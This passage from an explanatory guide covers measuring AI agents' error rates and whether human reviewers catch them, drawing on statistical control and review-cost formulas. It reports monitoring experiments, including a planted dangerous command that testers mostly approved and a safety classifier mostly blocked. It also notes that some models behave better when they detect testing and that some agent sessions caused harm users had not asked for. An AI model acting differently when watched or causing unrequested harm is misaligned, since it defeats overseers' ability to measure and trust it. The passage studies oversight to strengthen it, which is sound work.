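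Limits wide enough to give so few false signals also delay the detection of real changes. If the error rate doubles to 4%, each sample has about an even chance of showing it. If the rate rises to 3%, which means 100 more wrong decisions a month, only about one sample in eight will show it, so the change could easily go unnoticed for most of a year. Larger or more frequent samples shorten the delay. The formula assumes that every claim is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent of each other. If the mix of claims changes a lot from month to month, the limits will be too narrow, and separate charts for each type of claim will work better.

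The control limits are based on the process's actual performance, so an agent whose error rate stays at 2% is in statistical control even if the company can tolerate only 0.5%.

### Why reacting to every error can make things worse

Deming described a trucking company whose 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, such as leaving a carton behind. The company sent the driver a warning letter after each one. Deming calculated that chance could explain up to about 11 mistakes per driver, so the company was blaming most drivers for faults of the system. Seven drivers had made 12 or more, but they turned out to have unusually hard routes or high mileage. A count above the limit is therefore a reason to investigate before blaming anyone.

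The funnel experiment, a demonstration Deming used, shows how such reactions can make things worse. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes someone dropping marbles through a funnel at a target, around which they scatter. If the person moves the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss, the marbles scatter more widely than if the funnel stays still, because each landing then reflects both its own random error and the previous one. This doubles the variance. The Deming Institute calls these adjustments "tampering", which was Deming's word for them.

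The refund company would be tampering if it told the agent to be stricter about shoes after one wrong payment and more generous after the next wrong refusal. Each new instruction could cause the agent to make mistakes on claims it used to get right.

The experiment's lesson doesn't apply to every process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that industries with continuous processes have used active adjustment with excellent results for decades. Software also differs from the marbles in the experiment, because a single error can reveal a fault that staff can reproduce and repair, such as the agent misreading every date in a certain format. The company should still correct any wrong refund it finds, and it may need to stop the agent after one severe error. Deming warned against changing the whole process because of one result that chance could explain.

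### Errors multiply over many steps

The 2% is a rate per claim, however many steps the agent takes to settle it. In longer tasks, a small error rate per step adds up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance that all succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 82% |
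| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |

To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Supporting that figure takes 30,000 steps without an error. Judging 300 complete tasks covers the same 30,000 steps and doesn't require assuming how errors at different steps combine.

That assumption is doubtful. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that results from the research organisation METR fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and a task that an agent completes 99% of the time is about one-seventieth as long as one it completes half the time. Ord abandoned the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested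 that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ 20-fold for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time, so Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that even the falling risk may not be real. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same artificial task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. The largest reason appeared to be the longer lists in the prompt. Other models may behave differently, but an error rate per step measured on short tasks could underestimate the rate on long ones.

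Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude, an AI model, classified the runs, so the percentages depend on its judgement. The study covers only failures, so it does not measure how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

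### Average accuracy and consistency

Two agents with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One might get the same 2% of claims wrong every time, while the other has a 2% chance of getting any claim wrong. Staff can look for what the first agent's failures have in common, or send claims like those to a person. The second agent's errors follow no pattern in the claims, but a second attempt would usually correct them.

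Agents with similar average success rates can differ in how consistently they succeed, and only repeated runs can show the difference. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often report an average from a single run. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, 12 models attempted 73 tasks three times each. In 30.6% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two models had almost the same average success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first succeeded all three times on 50.7% of tasks and the second on only 42.5%.

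Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and succeeded every time on 47.5% of tasks. If each attempt had had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it succeeded every time on just 17.6% of tasks. These failure rates don't carry over to a refund desk with simpler claims, but the comparison shows why an average success rate is a poor basis for choosing a model.

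Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy more fully. They measure whether an agent:

- gets the same result when it repeats a task
- copes with faults and rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"
- can predict when it will fail
- limits the harm when it does fail

Tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 showed that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, had improved noticeably, but consistency had improved little. Violations were rarer in the newest models, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

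The overall trend is based on only two sets of tasks and depends on how they defined and weighted their measures. The gap between accuracy and consistency also has to close as accuracy approaches 100%. By their formula, an agent with a 98% chance of success on every task scores 0.92 out of 1 for consistency. Consistency is therefore most informative for agents that still fail often.

### Why test results may not hold in use

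An error rate describes a particular agent on a particular mix of cases, and both can change. After Christmas, the refund agent may receive many more gift returns, which its test set hardly covered. Milletarì and Kundu note that running more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better then than in real use.

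Technical settings such as time limits and network bandwidth can also change the same model's test scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, according to research at Amazon Web Services reported in *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The researchers found that improvements tuned to one version of a model tend to disappear when a new version arrives.

The company should keep sampling real claims after launch and record the model version and instructions used for each one, because error-free results from an old version are weak evidence about a new one. A company that checks 500 claims a month will have at most 1,500 per version if the provider updates the model every three months. Even if the AI made no errors on them, that sample only supports the conclusion that the error rate is below 0.2%.

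## Measure how many errors reviewers catch

In the refund example, the reviewer catches 60% of the agent's wrong decisions. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as professional testers did in one 2026 experiment, 173 of the 200 wrong decisions would reach customers each month instead of 80. Catch rates vary widely with the task, how often errors occur and how easy they are to see. A company can learn from published experiments what to worry about, but it has to measure its own reviewers to find its c.

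### Why reviewers miss errors

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, cautions that keeping a human in the loop depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Psychologists have spent decades studying the main reasons.

Attention fades when people watch for something rare. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second, and press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Most of the decline came early, so a break after two hours would have been too late to prevent it.

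People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are not tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, because they had learned to expect nothing and stopped searching sooner. If an agent improves from 2% wrong decisions to 0.2%, its reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, although reading a refund file is not the same as searching a picture.

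Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is a separate problem. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that usually told them when a gauge needed a response. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

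People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. The same reviewer could skim the files where the AI seems confident and overrule it without good reason in others.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

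Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long relied on users to approve its commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default on most individual and team plans with a classifier that blocks actions if they are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment that compares the classifier with human approval.

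A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with an AI agent in an environment built for the study and approved or rejected its requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

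Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements between the testers and the check. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. Letting either one block a command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's, which suggests that the commands the check missed were harder for people too.

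Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, most of them harmless. It may also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one planted command and those who clicked through requests fastest were probably the most likely to reach 50. Fewer interruptions might help, but fatigue cannot explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

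### What the experiment can and cannot show

One planted command per person is enough to measure the average of a large group. With 1,053 independent results, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But one command is too few to judge any individual tester, and the average might differ for other kinds of dangerous commands.

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. People guarding their own production database might well catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the check.

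Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment, so half of the comparison is missing. Anthropic also sells the product. In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make an agent safe. But he notes that the check misses 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about resisting attacks. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

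Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But that rate could be right if 97% of requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch either. The difference does suggest that users object more often when they have something substantial to judge.

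Many actions never reach a reviewer. About 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. If people see only three-quarters of the dangerous commands and catch 13.6% of those, they catch about 10% of all dangerous commands. A company that measures how many errors its reviewers catch should also count the actions that skip review.

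Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Its experiment doesn't test that advice, because someone who knows that a change is high-stakes may read it far more closely than they would read the fiftieth routine request.

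### Doctors with an AI that keeps getting worse

Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then scripted its advice to get worse. The advice was correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

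Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there. That is far better than 13.6%, but there were only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed would have averaged 50%.

The researchers also tested a popular remedy called "cognitive forcing" by having half the participants make their own judgment before they saw the AI's. In the last block, this half scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that forcing a first judgment does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

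The accuracy of participants' first judgments did not fall over the four blocks, but their confidence in those judgments did. In the later blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so people must have abandoned correct judgments after seeing wrong advice. The researchers tentatively suspect that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

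Participants also did badly in the first block, when the AI worked well. They scored 81%, but would have scored 90% by always following it. They must have overruled almost 10% of its correct recommendations, or more if they caught any of its wrong ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review article, describes the same behaviour among doctors, who often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

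Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers, who can see results across many patients, may be better placed to notice a malfunction. If a hospital had checked 50 cases a week and plotted the error rate on a control chart, with a normal rate of 10%, the upper limit would have been about 23%, and the jump to 40% would almost certainly have crossed it in the first week.

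Errors are probably harder to catch in clinical practice than in the experiment in some ways, and easier in others. Real malfunctions are often subtler than a fall to 0%, and busy doctors get tired. But doctors with a patient in front of them have more to go on than one sound recording.

### Errors that reviewers tend to let stand

The catch rate can depend on which way the AI is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was right. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked them all to give their own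 mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may take harshness as a sign of competence.

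The errors in both groups are a larger problem than the 22% difference between them, which shows how much worse teachers did when they believed a machine had made the suggestion. The suggested mark was always wrong by three points, and the teachers needed only to count the correct answers in front of them. Yet their own marks were still off by about half that amount on average in the harsh version, and by more in the lenient one. Real marking is less clear-cut than a labelled checklist, so teachers could rely on the suggestion more or less than they did here.

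A refund reviewer might likewise be more likely to let the agent's wrong refusals stand than its wrong payments, so the company should calculate a catch rate for each. If the two errors are equally common, an overall rate of 60% could mean that the reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments but only 30% of wrong refusals.

Some errors show up only across many cases. A lender may have good reasons for turning down one woman, so detecting discrimination requires comparing many applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. A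 third worked without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. With the fair AI the gender difference disappeared, but a bias by nationality remained.

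Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed it more often when it matched their own preferences. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, because their pay depended on the chosen applicant's performance, which the generic AI predicted more accurately than the fair one did (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

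EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Someone at the company has to compile these data from the decision log, because a reviewer who reads one file at a time never sees them.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

A reviewer can do more harm than good by overruling correct decisions. Suppose the reviewer stops a share c of the wrong decisions and a share f of the correct ones, and that every decision the reviewer stops is reversed. The final error rate is then:

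p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review lowers the error rate only if pc is greater than (1 − p)f. At the refund desk, where the error rate p is 2% and the catch rate c is 60%, review makes the results worse if the reviewer wrongly reverses more than about 1.2% of correct decisions. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, the limit drops to 0.06%, or 6 in 10,000, and few people are that consistent. This assumes that a false alarm ends in a wrong decision, so review does less damage if a false alarm only causes a delay.

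This helps to explain the best-known result on human-AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

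Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from another team's research that used the same method and equally accurate AIs:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. For a company, this means testing its reviewers and agent separately on the same cases. If the agent gets 2% of refund claims wrong and a clerk working alone gets 5% wrong, the average result from the meta-analysis suggests that having the clerk approve the agent's decisions could lead to more errors.

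The results behind this average vary widely, and the studies are dated. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested simpler classifiers. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found the same pattern when it used AI agents to collect more recent studies, almost none of which were in the original set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

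Meta-analyses like these also measure average performance, which is narrower than what many companies want from a reviewer. By that measure, a reviewer who wrongly changes ten $5 refunds but stops one $5,000 fraud would look like a failure.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Laws that rely on human reviewers have a problem if those reviewers often miss errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm decides a case, which is close to human review.

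He objects first that people cannot do what the policies ask, because most research suggests they don't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. His second objection is that the policies therefore do harm. They give agencies "a false sense of security" about faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the low-ranking official who approved the decision.

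Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. Adding a human would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, but Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone either.

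The later experiments mostly support Green's first objection, but they also show that catch rates vary too much to say in general whether review works. The doctors caught 58% of the wrong advice in the last block, and the software testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Even a reviewer who catches one error in seven may be worth having if each error costs $100,000. His second objection depends on the first, because an agency that can prove its reviewers catch most errors has some basis for feeling secure. It would still have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision.

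### Review that works

The strongest evidence against Green's argument comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening with or without AI support. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

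Radiologists decided whom to call back in both groups, so the trial shows that people and AI can together do better than two people. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, and it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, which is the subject of Green's objection. Evidence from colonoscopy has the same limit. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, cited in Knowable Magazine, concluded that AI-assisted examinations reveal more polyps than conventional ones.

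The bird experiment is more direct evidence, because the combination beat the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also found that people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Without it, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly. The paper attributes success to skill at questioning the AI, checking for errors and judging when to rely on it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so people may have less to add to a current one.

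People also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that participants were told whether their decisions were correct in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In experiments that explained the AI's advice but gave no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero.

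None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so something else about them could explain the difference. But a company loses little by telling its reviewers which errors they missed. Otherwise, most reviewers will never find out, because a wrongly approved refund looks like any other once the customer has the money.

### Test reviewers with planted errors

A company can test its own reviewers much as the vendor tested Anthropic's. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) advises executives who rely on human oversight to mix known errors in with the real cases and measure how many the reviewers catch. He writes that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature". Airports have long tested their screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

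The alternative is to audit what reviewers approve. Suppose the refund reviewer stops 120 wrong decisions in a month and approves 9,782, and an independent judge finds 4 errors in a random sample of 500 approvals. At that rate, about 78 errors got through in total, so the catch rate is about 120 / (120 + 78), or 61%. Because the sample contained only 4 errors, the true number that got through could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 200, and the catch rate from 37% to 85%.

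Planted errors give a more precise answer because the company decides how many there are:

| Planted errors | Number caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Twenty planted errors are too few to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 12 and one who catches 15 may be equally good, and a manager who reprimands the one who caught 12 repeats the mistake of the trucking company that sent its drivers warning letters.

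The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. The best way to make them is to copy errors that judges have found in random samples and change the names, dates and amounts. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts but only 20% of forged receipts. If 80% of the planted errors are wrong amounts and the rest are forged receipts, the measured catch rate will be 76%. If only 40% of the agent's real errors are wrong amounts and the rest are forged receipts, the true rate is 48%. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error avoids this problem and shows which kind needs another safeguard.

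Planting too many errors makes reviewers seem better than they are. Adding 100 planted errors to the refund desk's 10,000 monthly claims raises the share of wrong decisions from 2% to about 3%, which reviewers may hardly notice. If the agent got only 0.1% wrong, the same 100 would make errors eleven times as common. Judging by the experiment with rare tools, reviewers would then search harder than they do in a normal month. Spreading the 100 over a year would be closer to normal conditions, but the measurement would take longer.

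The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when or which ones. The software must stop a planted refund from going out if the reviewer approves it. It should also record how long the reviewer had been working, because a test that covers only the first half-hour of a shift will miss any later decline in the share of errors caught. If the software reveals the planted error afterward, the reviewer gets feedback that most experiments leave out.

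A reviewer who stops every decision would get a perfect score on a test that contains only errors. The company therefore also needs to include decisions that a judge has independently confirmed as correct, and measure what share of them the reviewer stops. It can then put that rate and the share of errors caught into the formula for the final error rate to see whether review reduces errors.

Planted errors only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors someone has already thought of, so the company should also keep auditing a random sample of approved decisions, even though the audit's estimate has a wide range.

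A low catch rate does not show why reviewers miss errors. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Even an attentive clerk with 58 seconds per file lacks at least the time to assess the output.

Neely would also have companies set thresholds at which the AI must defer to a person. A company could also set a minimum share of planted errors that its reviewers must catch, and set it before the first test so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. If reviewers catch fewer than half, for example, the company might stop counting their approval as a safeguard until a new test shows improvement. It should repeat the test whenever the agent changes, because a new version may make fewer of the errors that reviewers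 have learned to spot and more of a kind they have never seen.

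## Decide which actions to review and how many

Once a company has measured p and c, it can compare the cost of review with the losses that review prevents. Deming worked out the basic comparison for factories that inspect parts before building them into a product.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Let k1 be the cost of checking one item and k2 the cost of an error that escapes. Checking every item costs k1 per item. Checking none costs p × k2 per item on average, because a share p of the items are bad and each bad one costs k2. Checking is cheaper if p × k2 is greater than k1, which is the same as:

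p > k1 / k2

Under this rule, checking half of the items is never the cheapest choice. If checking one item saves money on average, so does checking the next, and the company should check them all. If checking one loses money on average, the company should check none.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a finished set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. In fact 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company wasted almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

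The rule assumes that a bad part always makes the finished product fail its final test, that a good part never does, and that the company has spare parts. The final test therefore catches every bad part that gets through, at a known cost. The error rate must also be stable, so even under "no inspection" the company checks enough items to confirm that it is. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, analysed several real cases and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Even after a long period, the factories in several of these cases had not improved enough to stop inspecting everything.

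Deming's rule also treats errors as separate events, whereas an agent may build on its own earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to the calculation. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected harm from each of them is h(1 + βa), where h is the harm without any spreading and β measures how strongly errors spread. When h is less than k1, the cheapest unreviewed share is:

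a = (k1 − h) / (2βh)

If the formula gives more than 1, the company should review nothing. In the paper's examples, the company should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when h is about a third of the review cost, and 92% of them when h is 80% of the review cost. Partial review can therefore be best for a programming agent that keeps adding to its own code. The refund agent decides each claim separately, so Deming's simpler rule fits it better.

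### When reviewers miss errors

Deming's inspectors find every bad part. A reviewer who catches only a share c of errors saves p × c × k2 per action, so review pays if:

p × c × k2 > k1

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 refund claims a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Each review costs $2 and each wrong decision costs $150 on average, so reviewing every claim costs $20,000 a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors prevents 120 of them and saves $18,000, so the company loses $2,000. A reviewer who catches 80% prevents 160 and saves $24,000, so the company gains $4,000. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches two-thirds of the errors. Under Deming's original rule, the company would review every claim in both cases, because the 2% error rate is higher than $2 / $150, or 1.3%.

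Now suppose another agent deletes customer accounts. Only 0.1% of its deletions are wrong, but each wrong one costs $50,000. A review costs $2 and, if reviewers catch 60% of errors, saves an average of $30 (0.001 × 0.6 × $50,000). Even if they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, each review would save $6.80. The case for review is far stronger for the deletion agent than for the refund agent, even though the deletion agent makes one-twentieth as many errors.

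### Separate the expensive mistakes from the cheap ones

The same difference can exist within one agent's work. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 refund claims are large. The agent gets 20 of them wrong, at $1,050 each, and 180 of the others wrong, at $50 each. The average is still $150 per error. With the 60% reviewer, the results are:

| Claims | Cost of review | Errors prevented | Loss prevented | Net result |
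| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 large | $800 | 12 | $12,600 | $11,800 gain |
| 9,600 small | $19,200 | 108 | $5,400 | $13,800 loss |
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | 120 | $18,000 | $2,000 loss |

The company should review all of the large claims and none of the small ones, even though reviewing everything would stop nine times as many additional errors among the small claims as among the large ones. The all-or-none rule applies to each kind of action separately.

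If reviewers don't have time to check every action worth reviewing, the company should start with those where a minute of review saves the most. An action that is likely to be wrong may still be a poor choice for review if the reviewer lacks the information to correct it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore recommends ranking cases by the chance of an error, the impact, the cost of review and whether a reviewer can change the outcome. In its test, when reviewers could check 20% of cases, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk alone on one measure and did better on another. That advantage depends on the test's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

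A cheap automated check can also select what people review. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives formulas for a system in which a screening model passes doubtful outputs to a more expensive AI reviewer, and the same formulas work for a human reviewer. Suppose a screen costs 5 cents per claim and flags 80% of the refund agent's wrong decisions and 10% of its correct ones. It flags 160 wrong decisions and 980 correct ones, or 1,140 claims in total. Screening and human review cost $2,780 a month. If the reviewer catches 60% of the flagged errors, the company prevents $14,400 in losses. But 40 wrong decisions go unreviewed, and the screen may mostly flag errors that are easy to see.

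### Add false alarms and waiting

A false alarm costs money too, and every claim that waits for a reviewer delays a customer. Let f be the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, k3 the cost of each false alarm and w the average cost of making an action wait. Review then pays if:

p × c × k2 > k1 + (1 − p) × f × k3 + w

At the refund desk, the 80% reviewer gains $4,000 a month before the costs of false alarms and waiting. If the reviewer wrongly stops 1% of correct decisions, the 98 false alarms cost $980 at $10 each to sort out. If waiting costs 20 cents per claim in complaints and lost goodwill, that adds $2,000 and cuts the gain to $1,020. At 50 cents per claim, review loses money.

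Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to AI-assisted work. If claims arrive at random and review times vary about as much as their average, the formula reduces to:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

If a review takes three minutes on average, a claim waits 12 minutes when u, the share of time the reviewer is busy, is 80%, 27 minutes when it is 90%, and 57 minutes when it is 95%. If a manager keeps every reviewer fully occupied, the queue will never clear.

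Errors that get through can lengthen the queue further if the same people have to handle the resulting complaints or repairs. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. Most tasks take only half an hour to check, but a few come back as long repair jobs. Tasks then wait longer than they would without AI, unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time doing everything by hand.

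Their model also predicts that even sensible reviewers will check less when they are busy, because each minute spent on one file delays all the others. In another example, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so the reviewer checks only drafts with at least a 33% chance of error, up from 11% before. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not observations of reviewers, but they suggest that a company should watch how many files its reviewers skim at the busiest times, when the work may also be riskiest.

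### Review as a bottleneck in software development

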